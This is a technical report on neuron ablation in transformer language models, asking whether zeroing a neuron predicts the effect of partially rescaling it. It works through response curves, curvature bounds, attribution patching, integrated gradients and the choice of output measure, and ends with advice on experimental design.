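# Whether switching a neuron off predicts the effect of turning it down

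## What it means to switch a neuron off or turn it down

Ablation is a standard way of finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher disables the part, runs the network again on the same input and measures how the output changes. Disabling a single neuron usually means setting its output to zero. Many other changes people make to neurons are milder, such as halving the output, raising it slightly, or retraining the network a little so that the output drifts. It is not obvious that zeroing a neuron also reveals what these milder changes do, but if it does, one quick experiment could replace many.

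Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each fact, they picked out the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, about four on average. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their outputs raised it by 31%. They did not test halving the outputs.

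The natural guess is that halving a neuron's output causes half the drop that zeroing it does, or about 14.5%. An answer with a probability of 0.40 would then fall to about 0.34, compared with 0.28 after zeroing. The three known points (down 29% at zero, no change at full strength, up 31% at double) lie close to a straight line, which supports the guess. But they are averages over thousands of facts, and curves that bend in opposite directions can average out to a straight line. Dai and colleagues' search method stepped each neuron from zero to its full output in twenty steps, but it added the slopes along the way into a single score, which doesn't show the shape of the curve.

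The effect also varies from model to model. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the same suppression to grammatical agreement. In GPT-2, zeroing the neurons tied to singular forms made singular verbs clearly less probable and left plural verbs almost unchanged. The effect was weaker in the larger LLaMA-2, which the paper attributes to each neuron mattering less in a bigger model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. When an effect is already small, half of it can be hard to measure.

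### What a neuron adds to the network

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. In this report, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP.

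The MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it out:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, $k_i$ holds the neuron's incoming weights, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and $b$ is a constant vector. The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, which measures how well the input matches the pattern in $k_i$. The vector $v_i$ is the neuron's write vector, which Geva and colleagues call a value. The write vector doesn't change after training, so the neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, and the input affects only the size and sign of the push. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering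 vector".

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). For BERT, that is 3,072 neurons in each of twelve layers. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, $f$ turns every negative match into exactly zero, and on a typical input between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons had an activation above zero.

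Most recent models use a gated design, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two matches and can be strongly negative. Shone and Dunlap describe one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, which reverses the sign of the write vector it adds. Turning a neuron down therefore means moving its activation towards zero, whether it is positive or negative.

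Turning a neuron down means multiplying its activation $a$ by a scale factor $s$. At $s = 1$ the model is intact, and at $s = 0$ the neuron contributes nothing. Scaling changes the sum in the residual stream by $-(1-s)\,a\,v$, where $v$ is the neuron's output weight vector, so halving the activation makes exactly half the change that zeroing makes at that point. If halving doesn't have half the effect of zeroing on the model's output, the discrepancy comes from later computation. It appears in the response curve $M(s)$, which gives the chosen output measure as a function of $s$.

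### Ways of changing an activation

Zeroing and halving are two of several related interventions. The table lists the value that each one substitutes for the activation $a$.

| Intervention | New activation | Does it still vary with the current input? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation (zero-ablation) | $0$ | No |
| Mean ablation | average of $a$ over a set of inputs | No |
| Replacement from another input | the value $a$ takes on that input | No |
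| Partial rescaling | $s\,a$, with $s$ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Amplification | $s\,a$, with $s$ above 1 | Yes |
| Additive shift | $a + c$, for a fixed number $c$ | Yes |

Papers use different names for these operations, especially for replacing an activation with one from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reserves "resample ablation" for a randomly drawn input and "counterfactual ablation" for a deliberately chosen neutral one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for a chosen counterfactual input too, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that others call the same operation activation patching. Researchers also disagree about which replacement value is fairest, since zero isn't necessarily a neutral state for a neuron. The meaning of the scale factor is more settled. *The Achilles' Heel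 of LLMs* (2025), for instance, writes it as β, where 0 masks the neuron completely and 1 keeps its original activation.

The last column of the table separates two kinds of intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which replace the function that computes it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one input and 8 on another. Full ablation sets both activations to 0, and mean ablation over the two inputs sets both to 6. Rescaling by half gives 2 and 4, so later layers can still use this neuron to distinguish the inputs, though less easily. In this respect, scaling by 0.01 is closer to leaving the neuron intact than to ablating it, even though it removes 99% of the activation.

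### Why researchers ablate, and why they want milder changes

The practice of switching neurons off comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to that region. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They deleted neurons one at a time and in groups, and found that neurons active only for one category, such as cats, were no more important to the network than neurons with no obvious preference. Looking at when a neuron is active would not have shown this. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

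Partial damage in lesion studies is easy to confuse with partial rescaling. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) varies the severity of damage by changing the share of weights it overwrites in a matrix. At 75% severity, some weights are overwritten and the rest are unchanged. Partial rescaling weakens one part of the model without removing any part.

Most practical work on models needs milder changes than switching a neuron off. Engineers steer a model by adding a fixed vector, which can be a neuron's write vector, to its residual stream while it runs. Dai and colleagues tried to update or erase single facts by editing the weights around the neurons they had found. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, adjusts many weights at once and typically shifts activations without eliminating them. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with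 the same neuron in the original to find behaviour that the extra training has hidden there. Because fine-tuning can also change the write vector, no scale factor describes its effect exactly.

The strength of such changes can matter as much as their direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He designed the vector to do this, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary neurons behave that way. But it shows that a stronger change doesn't always produce more of the same effect.

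### What "predict" can mean

The claim that fully ablating a neuron predicts the effect of partially ablating it may refer to the size of the effect, its sign, or the rank order of neurons.

The simplest rule for predicting the size of the effect, the proportional prediction, is that removing a fraction $1-s$ of the activation has $1-s$ times the effect of removing all of it. The 14.5% for BERT came from this rule.

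Predicting the sign of an effect means predicting only whether the output measure will rise or fall. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small study on an online forum, gives an example from the model Gemma-2-2B. Ablating one neuron reduced the lead of the right answer, "Austin", over the word "the", so one would expect shifting the neuron upward to increase the lead. Moderate upward shifts did, by 0.1 to 0.15 logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities), but large ones reduced it. The ablation therefore predicted the right sign only for moderate shifts. This example covers one neuron on one question, and the effects were slight.

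Comparing rank order across many neurons shows whether the ones that matter most under full ablation also matter most under a mild change. A rank correlation measures this agreement, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), a paper on image generation, used a rank correlation to compare a very small "differential" ablation with full ablation, based on how far each altered image was from the original. The small ablation captured the effects of the full one well. The correlation would be just as high if every estimated distance were ten times too short, because it depends only on order.

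A forecast can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that zeroing three neurons one at a time lowers a score by 30, 20 and 10 points, and that halving each one lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. Predicting that halving has half the effect of zeroing gets the order and signs right, but the predicted drops of 15, 10 and 5 are five times too large. Conversely, if the true effects are all smaller than a point, a forecast that is never off by more than a point can still get half the signs wrong and the neurons in the wrong order. A forecast with inaccurate sizes can still be used to shortlist neurons for study, but not to choose a steering strength.

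### Two scales of strength

"Strong" is ambiguous too. One scale is the fraction of the activation that an intervention removes, $1-s$, and on that scale nothing short of reversing the activation is stronger than full ablation. The other is the distance that the intervention moves the residual stream, compared with the length of the stream itself. This is the relative displacement:

$$g = \frac{(1-s)\,|a|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

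where $r$ is the residual stream at that token just after the layer, and the double bars denote a vector's length.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer both have write vectors of length 1, and the residual stream has length 100. The first is barely active, with an activation of 0.2. Zeroing it moves the stream by 0.2, so $g = 0.002$. The second is very active, with an activation of 8. Scaling its activation by 0.9 removes only a tenth of it but moves the stream by 0.8, so $g = 0.008$, four times as far as zeroing the first neuron. Scaling it by 0.975 would move the stream as far as zeroing the first. If a neuron's activation on some input is exactly zero, as it is for most neurons in the model of Geva and colleagues, zeroing it has no effect on that input.

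In real models, removing weak activations can have little effect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The share that can be zeroed is smaller in some other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Well over half of the activations in those models could therefore be zeroed together with little effect on the loss, and zeroing a typical one of them alone presumably has almost none.

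Steering a neuron can disturb the residual stream far more than ablating it normally would, even though ablation removes 100% of its activation. The *Neuron Persona Library* documents an experiment that pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each push. The experimenters set the size of the pushes at between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. Zeroing the very active neuron in the invented example gives $g = 0.08$, so even the smallest of these pushes moves the stream about six times as far. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

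A large displacement can have little effect on the answer. As a control, Dai and colleagues selected a second set of BERT neurons for their high activations. On text that stated the fact in question, these neurons had an average activation of 2.47, against 0.49 for the neurons that their main method had found. Zeroing the control neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5%, while zeroing the others lowered it by 29%. Unless the control neurons have much shorter write vectors, zeroing them moves the stream further, but in directions that matter little for that answer. Comparing a full with a partial ablation of the same neuron avoids this complication, because on a given input the scale factor changes only the length of the push, not its direction.

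## What a full ablation implies about a partial one

On a given input, everything that rescaling a neuron can do to the output fits on a single response curve, $M(s)$. Full ablation supplies one end of it, $M(0)$, and the intact model supplies the other, $M(1)$. The difference between them is the full effect, $D$:

$$D = M(1) - M(0) = \int_0^1 M'(s)\,ds$$

The second equality holds by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slope $M'(s)$ along the curve gives the total change. The interval from 0 to 1 has length 1, so the integral is also the average slope. An ablation experiment therefore measures the average slope but not how the slope varies along the curve. Curves with the same endpoints give the same ablation result, whether the output falls steadily as the neuron weakens, stays constant until the neuron is nearly off and then drops sharply, or rises before it falls.

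The proportional prediction fills the gap with a straight line between the endpoints:

$$L(s) = M(0) + sD$$

On this line, scaling the activation to $s$ costs $(1-s)D$, where the cost is the drop in the output measure from its intact value.

### How far the curve can stray from the line

The line is a good guide if the curve doesn't bend much. The second derivative, $M''$, measures the bending. If it never exceeds $K$ in size between 0 and 1, then

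$$|M(s) - L(s)| \le \frac{K\,s(1-s)}{2}$$

To prove this, we pick a scale factor $s$ and replace the line $L(t)$ with the parabola $L(t) + c\,t(1-t)$, choosing $c$ so that the parabola meets the response curve at $t = s$. The difference between the curve and the parabola is then zero at 0, $s$ and 1, so its slope must be zero somewhere between 0 and $s$ and again between $s$ and 1. Between those two points, the second derivative of the difference must be zero somewhere, and there $M''$ equals the parabola's second derivative, $-2c$. Since $c$ is $M(s) - L(s)$ divided by $s(1-s)$, we get $M(s) - L(s) = -M''s(1-s)/2$, with $M''$ taken at that point. Replacing the size of $M''$ with its largest possible value gives the bound.

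The minus sign means that a curve that bends downward throughout lies above the line, so a partial rescaling does less damage than its proportional share of the full ablation's damage. The reverse holds for a curve that bends upward throughout.

The bound is widest at $s = 0.5$, where it equals $K/8$. Suppose full ablation worsens the output by 0.4. If $K$ is 0.8, halving the activation worsens it by between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a usable forecast. If $K$ is 3.2, halving could worsen the output by as much as 0.6 or improve it by as much as 0.2.

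The bound on the absolute error shrinks to zero as $s$ approaches 1, but the predicted effect shrinks too. Dividing the bound by the predicted effect gives a worst-case relative error of $Ks/(2|D|)$, which grows with $s$ and is nine times as large at $s = 0.9$ as at $s = 0.1$. The same calculation shows that rescaling to $s$ is certain to move the output in the same direction as full ablation if $|D| > Ks/2$, a condition that is harder to meet for milder changes.

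Full ablation doesn't reveal $K$, but one more run with the activation halved gives some evidence about it, because $4[M(1) - 2M(0.5) + M(0)]$ equals $M''$ at some point on the curve. A large value proves that the curve bends, but an S-shaped curve can still give a value near zero if it crosses the straight line between its endpoints at the midpoint.

### Two curves that mislead

Two invented curves show how predicting a partial ablation's effect from a full one can fail. The saturating curve, $M(s) = \min(1,\ 0.8s + 0.6)$, rises to 1 and stays there. The humped curve, $M(s) = s(1.5 - s)$, peaks before the neuron reaches full strength.

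| Scale factor $s$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating curve | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its proportional prediction | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Humped curve | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Its proportional prediction | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

On the saturating curve, full ablation causes damage of 0.4, so the proportional prediction for halving is 0.2. Halving actually causes no damage, because the neuron has twice the strength it needs, and all of the damage happens in the second half of the reduction. This curve has a corner at $s = 0.5$, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the bound with $K$ doesn't apply. A cruder bound still holds. If every slope along the curve lies between $p$ and $q$, the error is at most $(q-p)\,s(1-s)$. Here the slopes are 0 and 0.8, so the bound at the midpoint is 0.2, which equals the actual error.

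With the humped curve, full ablation can also mispredict the direction of a partial ablation's effect. Full ablation lowers the output by 0.5, which makes the neuron look helpful. But scaling the activation to $s$ changes the output by $-(1-s)(0.5-s)$, which is positive for any $s$ between 0.5 and 1. Scaling to 0.75, for example, raises the output by 0.0625. The neuron is helpful compared with having no neuron, but it is too strong at full strength. With a similar curve, $M(s) = s(1-s)$, full ablation has no effect, although halving the activation raises the output by 0.25. So a null result from ablation doesn't guarantee that weakening the neuron does nothing.

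In BERT, the probability of the right answer may peak slightly near the neurons' normal activation. When Dai and colleagues zeroed their control neurons, that probability fell by 1.47% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it fell by 1.27%. A parabola through these averages and the unchanged baseline predicts that halving the activations would lower the probability by about 0.4%, while the proportional prediction is 0.7%. The effects are tiny averages over many facts, so this is at most a hint, but a straight line can't pass through all three points.

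If every neuron's curve has the same shape and only the size of the effect differs, halving gives the same rank order as full ablation, however bent the curve is. The order can change when the shapes differ. For example, the neuron with the saturating curve has an effect of 0.4 under full ablation and 0 under halving, while a neuron with a straight curve might have effects of 0.2 and 0.1. The saturating neuron then ranks first under full ablation but second under halving.

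### The slope at full strength

For a very small change, all that matters is the local slope, $M'(1)$. Taylor's theorem ties it to the full effect:

$$M'(1) = D + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(\xi)$$

for some point $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The local slope can therefore differ from the average slope by as much as $K/2$. On the saturating curve the average slope is 0.4 and the local slope is 0. On the humped curve they are 0.5 and −0.5.

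Local slopes take much less compute to obtain than ablation effects. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every neuron on a prompt in a single backward pass, whereas ablation takes a separate run for each neuron. A technique called attribution patching uses these slopes to estimate the effect of a larger change, multiplying a component's slope by the size of the change. This is the opposite of inferring a small change's effect from an ablation, but both inferences go wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the size of the change. Tests of attribution patching therefore show how far the full effect can differ from what the local slope predicts in real models.

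A slope-based estimate can be far from the measured effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about double the measured effects overall. When they moved the worst-estimated connections gradually from one value to the other, the curves bent downward.

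Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in slope estimates to the second-derivative (curvature) term, which depends on how the rest of the network responds and hardly at all on the component's own nonlinearity. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by slope, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. As a warning signal, they divided the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope estimate. When this ratio is near 1, even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. In the model Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. A scale factor acts on neurons after their nonlinearity, and for neurons measured at that point, correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2–7%, which is consistent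 with fairly straight curves.

The local slope $M'(1)$ can improve the forecast for halving. If the curve is a parabola, adding $(D - M'(1))/4$ to the straight-line prediction makes it exact. On the humped curve, this raises the prediction from 0.25 to the true value of 0.5. On the saturating curve, which isn't a parabola, it removes half the error. A parabola's slope at the midpoint equals its average slope. This may be why *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of swapping a model's whole internal state, and closer than gradients taken at the starting point.

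*Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues for ablation over gradients because gradients are local, even when averaged over many inputs, and can misjudge a component's overall importance in a very nonlinear model. That is right if the goal is to measure the component's total contribution. For someone planning a 5% change, the gradient is the better guide because it is local.

### Integrated gradients

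Integrated gradients, a popular way of scoring importance, uses slopes from the whole range, so it may look like a compromise between the two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, while avoiding the problem of flat spots. They illustrated the problem with a function much like the saturating curve, which falls from 1 to 0 as its input goes from 2 to 0 but has a gradient of zero at 2. Their method moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered.

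Dai and colleagues applied the method to single neurons, with zero as the baseline. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activation, the response curve is $M(s) = P(sa)$, and by the chain rule its slope is $a\,P'(sa)$. Their score is then

$$\text{Attr} = a\int_0^1 P'(sa)\,ds = \int_0^1 M'(s)\,ds = D$$

So the score is the average slope of the response curve, which equals the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. This is a case of what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in output. Integrated gradients can therefore detect effects that a single gradient misses where the curve is flat. But it predicts the effect of halving the activation no better than a full ablation does, because both give the same number.

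In practice a sum replaces the integral. *SAGE* (2024) recommends the method because an output measure need not change linearly with an activation, and writes it as an average of gradients at several intermediate activations. Dai and colleagues use twenty steps, at $s = 0.05, 0.10$ and so on up to 1. For the humped curve, these give 0.45 instead of 0.5, because the sample points are skewed towards the full-strength end. Averaging the ten slopes from 0.55 to 1 and multiplying by the distance of 0.5 estimates the drop in output from halving the activation, and running totals trace out the entire curve. Anyone who computes integrated gradients this way and keeps the individual slopes can get the response curve with almost no extra computation.

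A related score called conductance can differ from the effect of zeroing a neuron alone. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines it along a path that scales the network's input, which changes the neuron's activation along with every other neuron's. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that a neuron's total conductance is a form of integrated gradients taken along that path. Conductance therefore describes the neuron's share in a change to the whole network at once.

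### The output measure bends the curve too

So far $M$ has stood for any number computed from the output, but the choice of number affects the shape of the curve even if nothing inside the network changes. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong token, and the logit gap (the right token's logit minus the wrong one's) is $4s - 1$, which is linear in $s$. The probability of the right token is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The KL divergence measures how far the modified model's probabilities are from the intact model's, and accuracy depends only on whether the right token has the higher probability.

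| Output measure | Intact | Halved | Zeroed | Effect of halving, as share of full effect | Effect of scaling to 0.9, as share of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 3 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 10% |
| Probability of right token | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Loss | 0.049 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 21% | 1.8% |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.170 | 1.075 | 16% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | right | right | wrong | 0% | 0% |

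The proportional prediction is exact for the logit gap and too high for every other measure. For a 10% reduction, it overstates the KL divergence by a factor of about 26. Two researchers testing the same neuron this way could therefore disagree about whether ablation predicts partial rescaling just because one recorded logits and the other recorded KL divergence.

The probability curve can bend either way. If the model is less confident, with a gap of $4s - 3$, the intact gap is 1 and halving the neuron reverses the answer. Halving then has 68% of full ablation's effect on probability, compared with 32% before, even though the neuron contributes the same 4 logits in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make a similar point about replacing activations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, where they note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point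 or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

They trust the logit difference most. It is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so each component's contribution adds to it, up to the effect of normalisation. The log probability works well until the right answer becomes the top guess, after which it barely moves however confident the model becomes. Accuracy changes only when a threshold is crossed, which can make the component that causes the crossing look responsible for the whole effect. The logit difference can improve just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking the individual logits as well.

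The measure can also affect which parts of a network look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at different words of a factual prompt. Its ratio for how much the last token of the prompt's subject stood out was 4.33 when the effect was measured by probability and 1.22 when it was measured by logit difference. Agreement on rank order under one measure may not hold under another.

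KL divergence deserves special care because its curve is flat at $s = 1$ for every neuron. Let $p_k$ be the intact probability of token $k$, and suppose the intervention changes that token's logit by $\delta_k$. The new probability is $p_k e^{\delta_k}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all tokens, and substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} = \ln\Big(\sum_k p_k e^{\delta_k}\Big) - \sum_k p_k\delta_k$$

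where $q_k$ is the new probability. For small changes, $e^{\delta}$ is close to $1 + \delta + \delta^2/2$. The terms in $\delta$ cancel, leaving half the variance of the logit changes:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_k p_k\delta_k$$

For mild rescaling, each logit change is roughly proportional to $1-s$, so the KL divergence is roughly proportional to $(1-s)^2$. Halving a small change therefore cuts its KL divergence to about a quarter. *Learning to Infer* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, proves a bound that holds for changes of any size. The bound uses a probability-weighted sum of terms of the form $e^x - 1 - x$, where $x$ is a token's logit change relative to that of one reference token. For small $x$, each term is close to $x^2/2$.

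The slope at $s = 1$ is zero because KL divergence from the intact model is zero there and can never be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum of the curve. Syed and colleagues note that this makes attribution patching useless with KL divergence, since every gradient is zero at that point. Predicting the sign of the effect is also trivial, because any change to the probabilities increases the KL divergence, whether it helps or harms the answer.

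### Averaging over prompts

Most published effects are averages over many prompts, and an average curve can have a shape that none of the individual curves has. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from statistics, using a simulated outcome that rises by 5 for each unit of one variable when a second variable is positive, and falls by 5 per unit when it is negative. A model fitted to the data had a nearly flat average response to the first variable, as if that variable didn't matter. Plotting a separate curve for each observation showed two groups of lines, one rising and one falling.

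If a neuron supports the right answer on some prompts and the wrong answer on others, the average effect of changing it can differ in sign from the effect on a particular prompt. This happens with steering vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and attitudes. The average shift over all the sets was in the intended direction, but steering pushed the answer the opposite way on about a third of individual questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across the sets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also reports sets in which steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. An average effect with the right sign is therefore weak evidence about what the intervention does to any particular prompt.

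Training gives a further reason to expect cancellation in the average loss. Multiplying a neuron's activation by $s$ on every input has the same effect as multiplying its write vector by $s$, which is a change to the model's weights. If training has brought the weights to a minimum of the average loss, no small change to them can reduce that loss, so the slope of the average curve at $s = 1$ must be zero. The slopes on individual texts can still be steep, some positive and some negative. Real training stops only near a minimum, and the argument applies to data like the training data, but it suggests that slightly weakening a neuron will often barely change the average loss, even where full ablation clearly raises it.

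Averaging over prompts also smooths out thresholds. Suppose the logit gap is $4s - c$, where $c$ varies across prompts and is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The answer to each prompt is right when $s$ is above $c/4$ and wrong below it, but accuracy averaged over prompts is exactly $s$. Halving the activation therefore lowers average accuracy half as much as zeroing it does, which matches the proportional prediction. That prediction is still wrong for every individual prompt, because halving makes half of the answers wrong and leaves the rest right.

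Averaging cancels the errors caused by curvature only when the curves bend in opposite directions, and often they don't. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of slope-based estimates tend to recur for the same component from prompt to prompt, and that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. By measuring the true effects of attention heads on a small set of prompts, they learned corrections that cut the error in average effects on a fact-completion task by 75–79%. A similar method might work for partial rescaling. One could halve the activations of a sample of neurons, find the typical error of the proportional prediction, and adjust the other predictions by that amount.

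### How to test the prediction

Choosing the neurons with the largest ablation effects and then testing them on the same prompts favours neurons whose measured effects were inflated by chance or whose curves happen to drop steeply near zero. It is safer to choose the neurons on one set of prompts and draw their curves on another.

A workable grid of scale factors is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with 1.1 added to show whether the output is near a peak. The extra points near 1 matter because the relative error can be largest there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a similar five-step grid on groups of attention heads, with matched random heads for comparison and four samples of prompts. The researcher should record the logit gap and the measure used in the final claim at every point.

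The first step is to plot a separate curve for each prompt. Two refinements from Goldstein and colleagues help here. One is to shift the curves so that they all meet at a chosen point, here $s = 1$, which keeps differences between prompts in the intact output from hiding differences in how the output changes with $s$. The other is to plot the slopes of the curves. If the slopes split into positive and negative groups, the average curve hides opposite effects.

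Random neurons from the same layer can serve as controls. Ideally, zeroing them moves the residual stream about as far as zeroing the neurons under test. Otherwise, a difference in the shape of the response curves may only reflect how far the residual stream moved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons in general, citing studies in which standard methods found plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. Twenty random draws can be enough, since a result more extreme than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just below the customary 0.05.

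Numerical noise can also hide the effect of a mild change. Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a small change to a residual stream vector with a large norm. Suppose full ablation shifts the logit gap by 0.05 and rounding shifts it by 0.01. If the effect is proportional, scaling the neuron to 0.9 shifts the gap by 0.005, half the size of the noise. Repeating the intact run with different batch sizes gives a rough estimate of the noise, and running the model at higher precision reduces it. Effects smaller than the noise shouldn't count as successes or failures in predicting the sign.

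Each of the three meanings of "predict" needs its own score. For size, a natural choice is the average size of the prediction error at each scale factor, divided by the average size of the true effect. Always guessing "no effect" scores 1, so a proportional prediction that scores above 1 is worse than that guess. Averaging the ratio of partial to full effect across prompts is a poor alternative, because the ratio becomes very large when the full effect is close to zero. For sign, the score is the share of effects above the noise floor that go in the predicted direction, compared with the share that always guessing the more common sign would get right. For rank order, the score is the correlation across neurons between the full and partial effects, computed within each prompt as well as on the averages over prompts. Recomputing each score on many random subsets of the prompts shows how much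 it depends on the particular prompts.

Zhang and Wang found that slope-based estimates can rank attention heads well but still estimate effect sizes poorly. Of the model and task combinations where they compared head rankings, the estimates matched the measured order best on fact completion in Gemma-2-2B, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But on the same task, the estimates for the five most important components were off by an average of 52% of the full range of measured effects.

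## How straight the measured curves of single units are

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured how the probability of a right answer changes as one neuron's activation moves, and found that most of the curves were close to straight. This is the best evidence so far that a full ablation predicts a partial one. They tested seven models, from BERT to Llama2-70B, on factual prompts with one-token answers that the model got right, such as the name of Japan's capital. On each prompt they shifted a neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2 and reran the model after each shift, which took 100 runs per neuron. This range covers most of the activations in these models.

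Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear on a prompt if shifts in its activation within ±2 had a correlation of at least 0.95 in absolute value with the change in probability. In samples of 100 random neurons per prompt, 96.6% met this standard in Llama2-7B and 92.1% in Llama2-70B. The share was about 95% in two Llama 3 models and 92% in two versions of BERT, but only 65.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper does not explain why. The correlations were weaker for wider shifts but still strong on average at ±10. Zhao and colleagues call the slope of the best-fitting line the neuron empirical gradient.

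These curves apply to ablation because setting an activation to zero is one such shift, and halving it is a shift half as large. If a neuron's activation lies between −2 and 2, the whole path from full strength to zero falls within the range tested for linearity. Wherever the curve is straight along that path, halving the activation has half the effect of zeroing it.

### Random neurons are mostly weak

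Researchers usually choose a neuron to study because ablating it had an effect, rather than at random. Most neurons have very little effect, and almost any smooth curve looks straight when the output moves so little. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report on the same kind of experiment, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga added up the sizes of the gradients of the right answer's probability over all neurons. The total was 129.7 in BERT-base and 0.36 in Llama2-7B, which has about 350,000 neurons. The average Llama neuron therefore had a gradient of about one millionth, and shifting its activation by 2 would change the probability by about two millionths.

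*Neuron Empirical Gradient* explains the linearity in much the same way, as a first-order Taylor approximation, which holds for small changes. It also notes that correlations were higher in larger models, where each neuron has less influence.

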